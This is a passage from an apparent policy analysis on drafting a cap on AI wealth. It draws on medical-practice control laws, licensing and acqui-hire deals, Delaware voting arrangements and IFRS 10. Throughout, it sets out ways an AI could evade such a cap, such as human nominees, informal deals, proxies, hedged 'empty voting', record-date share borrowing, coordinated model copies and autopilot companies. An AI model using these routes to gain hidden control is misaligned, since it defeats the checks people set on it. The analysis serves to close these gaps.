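The California Attorney General argues that it does. A doctor who knows that the manager can take the practice away will consider the manager's wishes, even if the manager never makes a threat. The brief relies on a 2015 California decision, *Epic Medical Management v. Paquette*, in which the court asked whether an unlicensed party "exercises or has retained the right to exercise control" over a practice. The brief criticizes both sides in the fertility case for proposing more permissive rules.

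According to BBK, the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, wants courts to examine whether each agreement interferes with clinical decisions. This is reasonable if the law is meant to protect patients, since a manager might hold the right for years without affecting anyone's treatment. The argument is much less persuasive for a wealth cap, which would limit the AI's power over a business no matter how well the AI used that power.

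Some rights to replace the owner of a medical practice give the manager little power. A practice needs a new owner if the old one dies or loses their medical licence, and it is ordinary for the contract to provide for this. An assessor should therefore check whether the AI can trigger the transfer itself and whether it chooses the new owner.

Managers may point to a clause promising to comply with all applicable laws and argue that it rules out improper uses of the replacement right. The Attorney General answers in the brief that a specific contract term prevails over a general one. A clause stating that an AI manager "does not control" a company should carry equally little weight if the rest of the contract gives the manager control.

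### Oregon's list of forbidden powers

Oregon's legislature addressed the problem in 2025 with Senate Bill 951, which House Bill 3410 then amended. *An Update on the Implementation and Implications of Oregon's New CPOM Laws* (Elliott, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) explains that a management company and its staff may not own most of a practice they manage, vote its shares or finance the purchase of a majority stake. Agreements that force a doctor to transfer shares are valid only for listed reasons, such as death, disability, loss of a medical licence or a breach of the management contract. The last reason may leave a loophole, because a manager that wrote enough duties into the contract might be able to find a breach whenever it wanted one.

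The law also bans "de facto control", which it defines partly through a list of decisions. A manager may not have the final say over:

- hiring, firing, pay and work schedules for medical staff
- staffing levels and the time a doctor may spend with a patient
- clinical standards and the coding of diagnoses
- prices, billing and debt collection policies
- contracts with insurers and other outside parties
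- advertising the practice under another company's name

Managers may still do the accounts, help with budgets, and buy or lease a practice's assets at market prices. The ban applies only where the manager's control affects clinical decisions or the quality of care. If a wealth cap limited its ban in a similar way, an AI could run all of a company's finances and stay within the rules. The list of decisions is useful to an assessor, who can investigate who made each one. A version for ordinary businesses would include setting the annual budget, appointing senior managers, borrowing, and selling major assets.

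New arrangements have had to comply since January 1, 2026, and those that existed before June 9, 2025 have until January 1, 2029. Both the state and private parties can sue, and the first major case came within months.

Eugene Emergency Physicians, a local group, had staffed the emergency departments of PeaceHealth, a non-profit hospital system, for about 35 years. In February 2026 PeaceHealth announced that it would replace the group with an arrangement involving ApolloMD, a management company based in Georgia. The doctors would work through a new Oregon company, Lane Emergency Physicians, whose only owner was a doctor in Illinois with ties to ApolloMD. The local group sued in April and called the new company a front. According to Elliott and colleagues, the group alleged that ApolloMD was negotiating the new company's contracts, recruiting doctors under the ApolloMD name and dictating their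 pay.

The hearings revealed that ApolloMD and the new company had no written contracts with each other. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai called the arrangement "a handshake and a wink" and said the lack of paperwork let ApolloMD conceal its control, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Oregon and California put corporate medicine to the test* (2026), a campaign group's account. PeaceHealth then dropped the plan and later signed a three-year agreement with the local doctors for two of the three hospitals involved.

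The American Economic Liberties Project's *Oregon Lawsuit Validates State Law Targeting Corporate Control of Medicine* (2026) calls the outcome the law's first major victory. The outcome is weaker as a precedent, because the parties agreed to dismiss the case on May 20, according to the docket in Georgetown Law's *Stapleton et al v. PeaceHealth et al* (2026). The judge's remarks suggest how he would have ruled, but no court has yet decided how much influence amounts to de facto control under the law.

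The case has two lessons for drafting a wealth cap. First, according to Elliott and colleagues, the restrictions on managers apply to companies that provide services under a written contract. ApolloMD might have argued that it was exempt because it had not written anything down. A cap should also cover informal arrangements, particularly since an AI and a human nominee could settle everything in conversation. Second, the doctors whom the arrangement would have displaced exposed it. They had a strong reason to sue and knew how the emergency departments worked. Letting competitors and employees bring claims could help enforce a cap where officials had no reason to look.

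### California's law and settlements

California's response, SB 351, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with doctors' and dentists' judgment or controlling matters such as clinical hiring, billing and the choice of equipment, and it voids contract terms that would let them do so. Health Law Advisor's *California Governor Signs SB 351* says these requirements largely reflect existing case law and guidance, so the main change may be in enforcement. A second law, AB 1415, generally requires 90 days' notice to a state agency before certain deals involving management companies and investors. A similar rule would let an assessor read an AI's management contract before it took effect.

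SB 351 applies only to two kinds of investor. According to Cooley's *California's New Laws Targeting Nonclinical Influence on Healthcare* (2025), it covers those "involved in any manner" with a practice, but a manager without backing from either kind faces only the older doctrine. If a cap on AI wealth defined control by the type of contract or company involved, the AI could avoid the cap by choosing a type the drafter had not thought of.

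The state has also reached two settlements. In May 2026 Aspen Dental, a dental office manager owned by private equity firms, agreed to $2 million in penalties and $300,000 in restitution, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Settlement with Aspen Dental* (2026). The Private Equity Stakeholder Project reports that the settlement restricted Aspen's rights to replace the dentists who owned the practices, its control over their property, and its use of fees based on revenue or profit. Ropes & Gray's *California AG Settlement with Aspen Highlights Heightened Scrutiny of CPOD Structures* (2026) adds that the settlement covered the practices' dealings with suppliers and insurers.

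In June the state settled with Carbon Health, a chain of clinics that had filed for bankruptcy. The Attorney General had alleged that Carbon Health's management company could replace the clinics' owner. BBK report that the deal included $4.4 million in penalty claims against the companies and a $100,000 penalty for a co-founder. Both settlements needed court approval, and neither included an admission of wrongdoing. They show which contract terms the state considers most dangerous, but they don't establish that those terms are illegal.

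### What an exclusive licence transfers

A patent needs much less managing than a clinic, and a single licence can transfer nearly all of the patent's value. A licence is permission to use something that belongs to someone else. Under a non-exclusive licence, the owner can still use the property and license it to others. An exclusive licence bars everyone else from using it, usually including the owner.

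Suppose a patented process cuts the cost of making a part from $50 to $40, and customers buy a million parts a year. An AI with an exclusive licence can earn almost $10 million a year by charging just under $50, a price that competitors using the old process cannot profitably undercut. If the AI pays the patent's owner $200,000 a year and the patent has 12 years left, the licence is worth about $67 million at a 10 percent discount rate, and the owner's royalties are worth $1.4 million.

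The same can happen with a dataset or the weights of an AI model, though copying creates a further problem. A patent licensee has to stop using the invention when the licence ends, and outsiders can often tell whether it has stopped. But a company that licensed a model may keep a working copy after the licence ends, and the owner may be unable to prove it.

US patent law has a test for deciding when a licensee has received so much that it counts as the owner. The issue arises because a patent owner can sue infringers alone, while an ordinary exclusive licensee generally has to bring the owner into the case. A licensee that holds "all substantial rights" in the patent can sue without the owner. In *Alfred E. Mann Foundation v. Cochlear* (2010), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, listed what judges consider:

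- whether the licensee alone may make, use and sell the invention
- who may sue infringers, and who shares in the damages
- how freely the licensee may sublicense or transfer its rights
- how long the licence lasts, and whether the rights return to the owner afterward or after a breach
- whether the owner supervises the licensee or still pays the fees that keep the patent in force

The right to sue is often the most important of these. In *Mann*, the licensee had the first chance to sue, but the foundation that owned the patents could sue if the licensee declined. The court held that this was enough for the foundation to remain the owner. In an earlier case, *Vaupel v. Meccanica* (1991), an inventor kept a veto over sublicences and would get the patent back if the licensee went bankrupt or stopped production. He did not keep the right to sue, and the court treated the licensee as the owner.

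This emphasis on the right to sue makes sense for a rule about lawsuits, since a defendant should not face two claims over the same patent. In a wealth cap it would make evasion easy. The AI in the example could leave the patent's owner with a right to sue that would never be used, keep its $67 million licence and report that it owned nothing. The factors concerning exclusivity, duration and transfer are better evidence of who has the patent's value. A spending cap could count the licence at fair value, which already reflects all three.

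### How Microsoft acquired Inflection's business without buying the company

Inflection was a start-up that developed AI models and a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of its staff, including two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. In a separate agreement, Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims over the hiring in return for payment. Microsoft did not take over the company, which kept its products and appointed a new chief executive.

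Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed the deal under a law that applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. The law defines an enterprise as all or part of a business's activities, so the CMA could find a merger even though no company had been sold. Microsoft objected that it had acquired only "bare assets", the kind of things any growing business buys. It argued that each employee had decided to move and that the licence merely protected them from being sued for using what they knew. Inflection still owned its technology and could license it to anyone.

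In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA rejected these arguments. It asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately on the open market, and whether the extra benefit came from their having worked together at Inflection. It concluded that Microsoft had gained a team with shared know-how and established projects, which could continue its work on consumer AI almost immediately. The CMA thought that the licence reinforced this finding but that the team alone would have been enough, because technology in this field soon becomes obsolete without people to develop it.

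Microsoft had to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection for a time to provide engineering and technical support. This backs the CMA's view that the business had moved to Microsoft.

The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal in September 2024, because Pi had few users and competitors did not see it as much of a threat. At this stage the CMA only had to believe that there "is or may be" a merger, so its finding met a lower standard than a final ruling on control would.

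A control test that looks at one company at a time would miss this kind of deal. Microsoft did not need to direct Inflection after March 2024, because the part of the business it wanted had already left. An AI could do the same by hiring a company's staff and licensing its technology, and an assessor might see only salaries and a licence fee. Under the CMA's approach, the assessor would trace the activity to where it had moved and count it there. The CMA's comparison with the open market would also prevent a cap from treating every new employee as an acquisition.

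### Nvidia, Groq and the value of exclusivity

On December 24, 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a much larger deal of this kind with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia would pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's designs and hire many of its key employees, including its chief executive and president. US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia that the deal appeared structured to evade antitrust scrutiny.

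The US Justice Department began looking into Nvidia's deal with Groq soon after the announcement and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to a Reuters account that PYMNTS carried. The investigation became public in September 2026. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* explains that a case could be hard to prove because antitrust enforcers usually look for a change in who controls a company, and a licence that others can also obtain does not give Nvidia control of Groq. Nvidia says the deal is good for innovation and consumers.

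In principle, a licence is worth much less if it isn't exclusive. If the owner of the patent in the earlier example licensed a second manufacturer, the two manufacturers would compete, and the price of the part would fall from nearly $50 toward $40. Customers would get most of the $10 million a year that the AI had been earning. An exclusive licensee can also decide who else may use the invention, which gives it power over other businesses. For this reason, as Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* notes, the CMA considered Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology relevant when it examined the two companies' partnership.

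But a non-exclusive licence can be exclusive in practice. Another chipmaker could still ask Groq for a licence, but many of the people best able to explain and improve the designs now work for Nvidia. By the CMA's reasoning about Inflection, the designs will lose value without them. A buyer is also unlikely to pay $20 billion for a licence alone if it expects its rivals to get the same technology on similar terms, so much of the money was probably for the team or for weakening a competitor.

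In a letter to the antitrust agencies, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) describe similar deals by other technology companies. In 2025 Meta hired the top staff of Scale AI and took a large minority stake in the company, and Google hired the founders of Windsurf and took a non-exclusive licence. In January 2026 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission announced that the agency would investigate such hiring deals. An assessor who finds a deal like this involving an AI could ask who else has taken a licence since, and whether the company that granted it still has anyone who can develop the technology.

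## Voting agreements, proxies and board rights

A company's shareholders elect its directors, who choose its chief executive and approve its largest deals. An AI that could direct the votes on other people's shares could therefore decide who runs a company without owning any of it. It could do this even in Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* bars it from sitting on the board itself by requiring every director to be a natural person.

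### Ways to hand over votes

The main arrangements under Delaware law differ in what they transfer and how firmly. The charter in the table is the company's founding document.

| Arrangement | What it transfers | How long it lasts | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting agreement | A promise about how to vote; the shareholder still casts the votes | As long as the contract runs | The other shareholders who signed |
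| Ordinary proxy | Authority to cast the votes | Three years unless it names a longer period, or until the shareholder withdraws it | Nobody can hold the shareholder to it |
| Irrevocable proxy | Authority to cast the votes | The same period, but only while the holder keeps a sufficient interest in the shares or the company | The proxy holder |
| Voting trust | Title to the shares, along with the votes | Any period the agreement sets | The trustee, and the former shareholders if the trustee breaks the terms |
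| Right to elect directors | One or more board seats | As long as the charter grants it | Holders of the class of shares that has the right |
| Contractual veto | Power to block certain actions by the company | As long as the contract runs | The veto holder |

The Delaware Code allows an irrevocable proxy to be based on an interest in the company generally, so a loan would probably qualify. The AI in the earlier example lent $30 million to a company whose founder has 3 million of its 4 million shares. If the founder gave it an irrevocable proxy for those shares, the AI would control 75 percent of the votes without converting any debt. It would lose those votes once the company repaid the loan.

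At least two shareholders must sign a voting agreement, but instead of settling their votes in advance, they can agree to follow a procedure, such as voting as an AI recommends. Each could then sue any other who ignored the AI's advice, even though the AI would be neither a shareholder nor a party to the contract. An assessor who looked only for contracts in the AI's name would miss the agreement.

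A cap based on legal title would also treat two very similar arrangements differently. If an AI were the trustee of a voting trust, the cap would count the shares at full value, even if the dividends went to the former shareholders and the AI could not spend any of the money. If the AI instead held an irrevocable proxy over the same shares, it would have the same votes, but the cap would not count them.

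Counting board seats can mislead too. A Delaware charter can let one class of shares elect particular directors and can give those directors extra votes. On a board of five, a director with five votes can outvote the other four together.

Delaware requires a company to keep a copy of any voting trust agreement where its shareholders can read it. The sections of Delaware's corporate law on proxies and private voting agreements contain no similar duty, so a wealth cap would have to give the assessor power to demand proxies and private agreements.

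### How a minority can win

Suppose a company has 100 votes and an AI controls 30 of them through a voting agreement. If 70 votes are cast at the annual meeting, including those 30, a majority takes more than 35, so the AI needs just over 5 of the other 40, or about one in eight. If turnout drops below 60 votes, the AI has a majority on its own.

If a bloc holds a fraction *b* of all votes and turnout is *t*, it needs more than (*t*/2 − *b*)/(*t* − *b*) of the other votes cast to win a majority. The result depends on whether an assessor measures turnout among all holders or only among those outside the bloc. For example, if an AI controls 30 of 100 votes and overall turnout is 70 percent, the other holders cast 40 votes and the AI needs more than one in eight of them. If 70 percent of the *other* holders vote, they cast 49 votes and the AI needs almost one in five.

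It also matters who the other voters are. Imagine that each of them decides by tossing a coin:

| Who casts the other 40 votes | Chance that the AI's side wins |
|---|---|
| One holder with 40 votes | 50 percent |
| Two holders with 20 each | 75 percent |
| Four holders with 10 each | 94 percent |
| 100 holders with 0.4 each | Over 99.9 percent |

With four holders, the AI loses only if all four oppose it, which happens one time in 16. With 100 holders, at least 88 would have to oppose it.

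Real shareholders read the same news, and many large funds take the same advice on how to vote, so their votes are less independent than coin tosses. A scandal could turn most of them against the AI at once. An organized opponent is a bigger obstacle. If a rival casts 30 of the other 40 votes, the AI needs more than half of the remaining 10, and a rival with more than 35 votes always wins. An assessor would need attendance figures from past meetings and a list of the other large holders, much the same facts that IFRS 10 uses in its examples on minority holdings.

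Voting rules can also help the bloc. Unless a Delaware company chooses otherwise, the candidates with the most votes become directors, even without a majority. If three groups compete for the board, a group with 30 votes beats groups with 25 and 15. Most other resolutions need a majority of the shares present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

Removing directors before their terms end is harder, because it takes a majority of all the shares entitled to vote, including those whose owners don't vote. The holders of the other 40 votes could not remove the AI's directors early even if they all agreed. They would have to wait and win the next election.

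### Votes without a financial stake

An ordinary shareholder who votes for a bad decision loses money on it. *Empty Voting and Hidden (Morphable) Ownership* (Hu and Black, 2006) examines investors who have separated their votes from that risk, a practice it calls empty voting. It explains that such an investor's financial stake in the company may be small, zero or even negative. An investor with a negative stake profits when the share price falls, and so has a reason to vote for decisions that harm the company.

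In 2004, the hedge fund Perry owned about 7 million shares of King Pharmaceuticals, a drug company. Mylan Laboratories, another drug company, agreed to buy King at a large premium. Mylan's share price fell, and some of its shareholders opposed the deal. Perry then bought 9.9 percent of Mylan and hedged the shares, so that changes in their price would not affect it. It could now vote for the purchase as one of Mylan's largest shareholders. Each extra dollar that Mylan paid per King share would earn Perry about $7 million, at the expense of Mylan's other shareholders. The companies abandoned the deal in early 2005, before Mylan's shareholders voted on it.

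The banks in the CSX dispute held votes of this kind too, although they had not set out to influence the company.

Hu and Black also describe a cheaper technique they call record date capture. A company gives votes to whoever holds its shares on a record date, which in Delaware falls 10 to 60 days before the meeting. Someone who borrows shares for that day can vote them weeks after returning them. At a fee of 1 percent a year, borrowing $100 million of shares overnight costs about $2,700.

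A cap that counts only economic value would miss both methods. If an AI borrows $1 billion, buys a tenth of a company and hedges the shares, the debt offsets the shares' value and the hedge keeps the AI's net wealth near zero whatever happens to the share price. The AI then has 10 percent of the votes but almost no measured wealth. If an AI acquires shares just for the record date, which determines who can vote, it may no longer have them when its holdings are valued.

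A drafter could address this with a separate limit on votes, set as a percentage of each company's votes and measured on that company's record date. The limit would apply to any votes the AI could direct, whether through shares, proxies or agreements. It would also restrict an AI that voted shares for pensioners, so the drafter would have to decide whether to count votes that an AI casts on clients' instructions.

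### The Moelis agreement

A contract with the company itself can make votes less important by requiring the directors to get permission, whoever elected them. The investment bank Moelis & Company signed such a contract with its founder, Ken Moelis, in April 2014, the day before its shares began trading. Under the terms described in Potter Anderson's *Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis*, the board needed the founder's written consent for 18 kinds of action, including borrowing or issuing shares above certain amounts, appointing or removing certain officers, and signing major contracts. The board could also have no more than 11 members and had to nominate the candidates he chose.

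*Contract Rights and Control* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2025) puts the founder's stake at about 6.5 percent of the equity and 40 percent of the votes. InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026) gives him 96.8 percent of the votes in 2014, though the two voting figures may describe different dates. If he held 40 percent, the contract gave him power that his votes alone did not guarantee, whereas with 96.8 percent he could have replaced the board anyway.

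A pension fund that owned shares in the bank sued in 2023. In February 2024, the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, struck down the consent requirements and several other terms (*West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*). Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company unless the charter provides otherwise. The court asked whether the contract dealt with the company's internal governance, and then whether it restricted the board too much. It found that the consents covered "virtually everything the Board can do", according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Invalidates Stockholder*. It did not object to a company's promise to nominate a shareholder's candidates.

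The ruling worried corporate lawyers because shareholder agreements are common. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite research that found them in about 15 percent of newly public companies, though few were as broad as this one. In another 2024 case, involving the software company N-able, the agreement let two investors name six of eight directors while each held at least 20 percent of the shares, and four if their holdings fell to 10 percent each.

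### The statute and the appeal

The legislature responded within five months by adopting section 122(18) in July 2024. It lets a company promise its shareholders that it will not take certain actions, will take them only with someone's consent, or will make its board do particular things. A term is still unenforceable if it contradicts the company's charter or if Delaware law would forbid it in a charter. Directors and controlling shareholders also keep their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty and care that come with power over other people's property.

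The section covers contracts with both current and "prospective" shareholders. An AI with an option to buy a company's shares could therefore ask for a veto over the company's budget before buying any. Shareholders with a proper purpose may inspect such a contract, but the public has no general right to see it.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling in January 2026 without deciding whether the agreement had been lawful. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* that the company could have put the same terms in its charter. The terms were therefore at most voidable, meaning valid until somebody challenges them successfully, and the pension fund had waited too long to do so. The 2024 statute did not settle the case because it was not retroactive.

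Moelis had held his rights for almost nine years before anyone sued. An assessor should count such a right while people obey it, even if a court might later cancel it.

A veto's strength still depends on its terms. The Delaware Supreme Court's *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner* concerned another company whose investors had to approve certain actions. A later agreement let the company act without their approval if its independent directors decided, unanimously and in good faith, that the action was in the company's best interest. This weakened the veto, but the investors could still block an action by persuading one independent director to side with them.

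### Who counts as a controlling stockholder

Delaware courts review deals more strictly when a controlling stockholder stands to gain at the other shareholders' expense. Judges used to decide case by case whether a stockholder had control. In 2024 the Court of Chancery held that Elon Musk, with 21.9 percent of Tesla's votes, controlled the company when it negotiated his $55.8 billion pay package. But it found that Larry Ellison, with nearly 30 percent of Oracle, did not control it.

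In March 2025 the legislature adopted a fixed definition. A person is now a controlling stockholder only if they meet one of three tests, counting their affiliates and associates:

- They own or control a majority of the votes in director elections.
- They have a right, by contract or otherwise, to "cause the election" of directors who hold a majority of the board's votes.
- They have at least one-third of the votes and the power to manage the business, and together these give them as much power as a majority holder would have.

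Musk's 21.9 percent would fall short of the one-third threshold in the last test, as would the 30-vote bloc in the example above, even if it won every resolution at a meeting. Someone who controls a company by contract alone may have no votes, in which case only the second test can apply. That test has no minimum shareholding, but it concerns only who chooses the directors.

Fisch and Davidoff Solomon think the second test is too narrow. Most agreements let a shareholder nominate directors, but a nomination may not "cause" an election if the other shareholders can vote the candidates down. In practice the candidates usually have the board's support and no opponents, so they win. More seriously, section 122(18) lets a shareholder make the board's decisions directly, without choosing any directors. Under the definition, a shareholder with that power but few votes might not be a controlling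 stockholder.

Northgate's AI would probably fail all three tests until it exercised its option, even if Northgate were a Delaware corporation, because Ruth still has all the votes.

In 2014, before the definition existed, the Delaware Court of Chancery rejected a claim of control by management contract. KKR, an investment firm, owned less than 1 percent of KKR Financial, a separate company that it managed and then bought. Morris Nichols' *Court of Chancery Provides Guidance* (2014) recounts that all of KKR Financial's officers worked for KKR, that the company relied on KKR completely for its daily management, and that ending the contract required a significant fee. The court still dismissed the claim because, according to Potter Anderson's *In re KKR Financial Holdings LLC S'holder Litig* (2014), the shareholders had not shown that KKR controlled the 12 directors' judgment of the sale. For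 a cap on what an AI commands, the contract and the exit fee would matter at least as much as the directors' independence on one deal.

Lawyers disagree about how far the 2025 definition reaches. Some professors argue that it applies only to the new statutory protections for deals with controllers, and that judges may still recognize other controllers under the older case law. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls this claim "jaw-dropping". The statute provides that nobody "shall be deemed" a controlling stockholder without meeting its criteria, but it defines the term only "for purposes of this section".

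Fisch and Davidoff Solomon would also treat a shareholder as controlling any decision that a contract lets it make in the board's place. A shareholder with the power to force a merger would owe duties over the merger but not over executive pay. The power to choose the chief executive might amount to general control. This approach works for judging one deal at a time, but a wealth cap requires deciding whether an AI controls the company as a whole. The assessor would have to consider all of the AI's contractual powers together and decide whether they cover the most important decisions.

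They would not normally count vetoes, because a veto only stops a company from acting. But an AI that can veto budgets can keep rejecting them until the board proposes the one it wants. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon concede that someone could use vetoes this way, but would leave the problem to the duty of good faith in contract law. That remedy depends on the company being willing to sue, which it probably won't be if the AI's allies sit on the board. A cap should therefore count a veto over the budget or the choice of chief executive.

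### Holders who act together

Several holders can also control a company together while each stays below a limit. US securities law combines their holdings if they form a group, and they must disclose the total once it passes 5 percent of a class of shares. The SEC rule, as quoted in the National Law Review, defines a group as two or more persons who "agree to act together" in acquiring, holding, voting or disposing of shares. Three funds with 2 percent each would have to report 6 percent if they had agreed on how to vote. Delaware's 2025 law similarly recognizes a control group of stockholders who together meet the definition of a controlling stockholder through an "agreement, arrangement, or understanding".

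The agreement can be informal. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023), the SEC declined in 2023 to define when investors "act as" a group or to create exemptions for conversations among institutional investors, and issued guidance on these questions instead. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Letter to SEC on Investor Group Status* notes that the guidance still requires some evidence of concerted action or an informal agreement, and criticizes it for not clearly explaining what conduct is enough.

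In the CSX case, Judge Kaplan found that TCI and 3G had formed a group by February 2007, ten months before they disclosed one. He relied on circumstantial evidence, including the funds' existing relationship, their conversations about CSX, and 3G's purchases of CSX shares soon after those conversations. The appeals court asked for more findings on the group, so the ruling is better as a guide to useful evidence than as a precedent.

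The same evidence would prove less about AI systems. Two funds that suddenly buy the same shares have quite possibly talked to each other, but two copies of one AI model might buy the same shares without any agreement, because they read the same news and reasoned in the same way. If a cap copied the SEC's rule, a thousand copies could together hold a majority of a company's votes without counting as a group.

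One solution would be to presume that copies of a model act together unless they can show otherwise. This would also combine the holdings of two unrelated pension funds that use the same model with separate instructions, so the assessor would need to check who instructs each copy and whether the copies share goals or information. Accountants face a related problem with de facto agents, who act for someone else without a contract requiring it.

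## Testing for control under IFRS 10

An assessor who has collected an AI's options, contracts and proxies must then decide whether together they give it control of a business. Accountants face the same decision when a company prepares group accounts. Under IFRS 10, which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) issued in 2011, these accounts generally have to include every business the company controls, even one in which it owns no shares.

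IFRS 10 replaced two older rules. One defined control as the power to govern a company's policies. The other covered special-purpose vehicles and put more weight on who bore the risks and received the rewards. The IASB's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011) explains that accountants sometimes reduced this second rule to whether a company had a majority of the risks, and that companies could structure vehicles to avoid such a sharp threshold. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the G20 leaders and others asked the IASB to review how companies accounted for vehicles they kept off their balance sheets.

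The new standard has a single test for every kind of business. A party controls a business if it has all three of the following:

- power over the business, meaning the current ability to direct its relevant activities
- exposure, or rights, to variable returns from its involvement
- the ability to use its power to affect the size of those returns

The IASB considered recognizing power only where someone had an unassailable legal right to direct the business. This test would have required less judgement, but it would have excluded every minority shareholder without other rights and every holder of an unexercised option. The IASB rejected it because companies could have left businesses that they ran in practice out of their consolidated accounts. It still decided that the ability to direct a business always arises from rights of some kind, such as votes, options or a contract.

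Power under IFRS 10 depends on rights, which is a problem for a wealth cap because AI systems generally cannot hold legal rights today. On a strict reading, an AI could never have power over a company, even if the company's managers always followed its advice. The test becomes useful if the law lets AI systems hold rights, or if the cap treats rights that people or companies hold for an AI as the AI's own.

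### What the business is for

An assessor would start with the purpose and design of the business. In most companies, shareholders' votes decide everything important, so the assessor can then count them. But in some businesses the votes may cover only administration, while contracts determine the rest. Australia has adopted the standard with the same paragraph numbers, and the detailed guidance in the Australian Accounting Standards Board's *Appendix B* includes an example of such a business.

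In one example, a vehicle buys debts that customers owe to other businesses and collects the payments. If a customer defaults, the vehicle automatically sells the bad debt to an investor under a separate contract. Collecting payments on time requires no real decisions, so the only activity that matters is managing the bad debts. The investor therefore has power over the vehicle, even though the investor manages those debts outside it. In a similar example, the party with the right to manage bad debts has power even before anyone defaults. An assessor would need to read the contracts around a company as well as its founding documents.

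Setting up a business does not by itself give anyone control of it. Several parties usually negotiate the design, and some of them have no say afterward. The older rule on special-purpose vehicles was stricter about those that ran on "autopilot". Their fixed rules often counted as evidence that whoever wrote them had exercised control at the start and was still benefiting from it.

Companies that run on autopilot could be a serious gap in a cap on AI wealth. An AI might write a program to run a company for 20 years and give up the right to change the program. Under IFRS 10, the AI's part in the design would be a reason to look for rights it had kept, but would not prove that it had power over the company. The IASB's *Analysis of feedback* (2021) reports that when the board asked for comments on the standard, many respondents said it was hard to identify any relevant activities in a vehicle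 that simply held government bonds until they matured. A cap could close the gap by attributing a company on autopilot to the AI for as long as the program served the AI's purposes.

### Which decisions matter

Relevant activities are those that significantly affect a business's returns. They often include buying and selling goods, choosing assets, developing products and raising money. Decisions about them include setting budgets and appointing, paying or dismissing senior managers. At Northgate, letting out the warehouse and borrowing to buy another would qualify, but filing the annual return would not.

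Sometimes different parties direct different activities. In one of the standard's examples, two investors set up a company to sell a new medicine. One makes every decision about developing it and getting regulatory approval, and the other will make every decision about manufacturing and marketing. The investor that directs the activities that most significantly affect returns has power. The example lists factors to consider, including what determines the profit margin and how uncertain approval is, but does not specify which investor has power.

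The IASB chose this rule because it expected the rule would usually single out one party. If power had required directing all the relevant activities, anyone could have avoided having it by letting somebody else make a few decisions. But choosing between activities can be artificial. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) gave the example of a business that develops, produces and sells products, where each activity depends on the other two. The IASB reports that eight other respondents found it unclear whether to judge the activities over a company's whole life or only at its present stage.

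A cap can allow for more than one controller. If one AI develops the medicine and another markets it, the assessor could count the company toward both AIs' limits, since each directs a large part of the company.

Under IFRS 10, a company can also have no controller. Suppose five parties each own 20 percent of a company and appoint one director, and every major decision needs the votes of four directors, so no party controls the company. If the owners were five AI systems and the company were worth a trillion dollars, a cap based on legal title would count $200 billion of shares for each system. Adding a control test taken from IFRS 10 would not raise any system's total, because none of them controls the company.

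### Rights that give power

Only substantive rights, those the holder has the practical ability to exercise, count toward power. A high price, a penalty, a lack of information or the lack of anyone able to replace a manager can prevent the holder from exercising a right. If several people have to act together, the assessor also considers whether they have a way to do so, such as an independent board.

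A party can have power without using its rights. A shareholder with 70 percent of the votes who never attends a meeting normally has power over the company, and an active shareholder with the other 30 percent does not. In another example, an investor with 40 percent of the votes and a contractual right to appoint and remove the managers and set their pay has power even if it has never replaced anyone and probably never will. IFRS 10 thus supports the California Attorney General's view that a right to replace a medical practice's owner matters before anyone uses it.

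Protective rights do not give power. They protect the holder's interest, and they either concern fundamental changes to a business or apply only in exceptional circumstances. Examples are a lender's right to seize assets after a missed payment and a minority shareholder's right to approve unusually large capital spending. A right can be usable and still be protective. The accounting firm Grant Thornton warned the IASB that people often confuse whether a right is usable with whether it is protective.

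The Moelis agreement gave the founder vetoes over, among other things, large share issues and the appointment of certain officers. The veto over share issues would probably not count toward control, because IFRS 10 lists a minority shareholder's right to approve new shares or debt as an example of a protective right. The veto over officers seems more likely to count, because appointing senior managers is a decision about relevant activities.

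A veto over relevant activities can stop someone else from having power, but it is less clear whether it gives the holder power. National standard-setters raised this question with the IASB, pointing out that an investor who can block budgets and appointments is directing the company passively. The ICAEW's *Post-implementation Review* (2021) lists the same question among the hardest in practice. The IASB did not change the standard, so a cap meant to count a veto over the budget would have to include such vetoes expressly.

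A lender's rights under a covenant may be protective while the borrower complies, but a breach may let the lender make decisions about the business. The IFRS Interpretations Committee, which answers questions about the IASB's standards, concluded in 2013 that such a breach may require control to be reassessed, though the result may stay the same. Accountants told the IASB that the hardest cases are those where the lender does nothing and the old controller carries on as before. An AI that had lent $30 million to a company in default could be in this position for years.

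### Options and convertible debt

Under the older rules, accountants treated the holder of any currently exercisable option as already having the votes, even if the holder could not afford to exercise it. Under IFRS 10, potential voting rights count only if they are substantive. Someone with 40 percent of the votes and a substantive option on another 20 percent is likely to have power.

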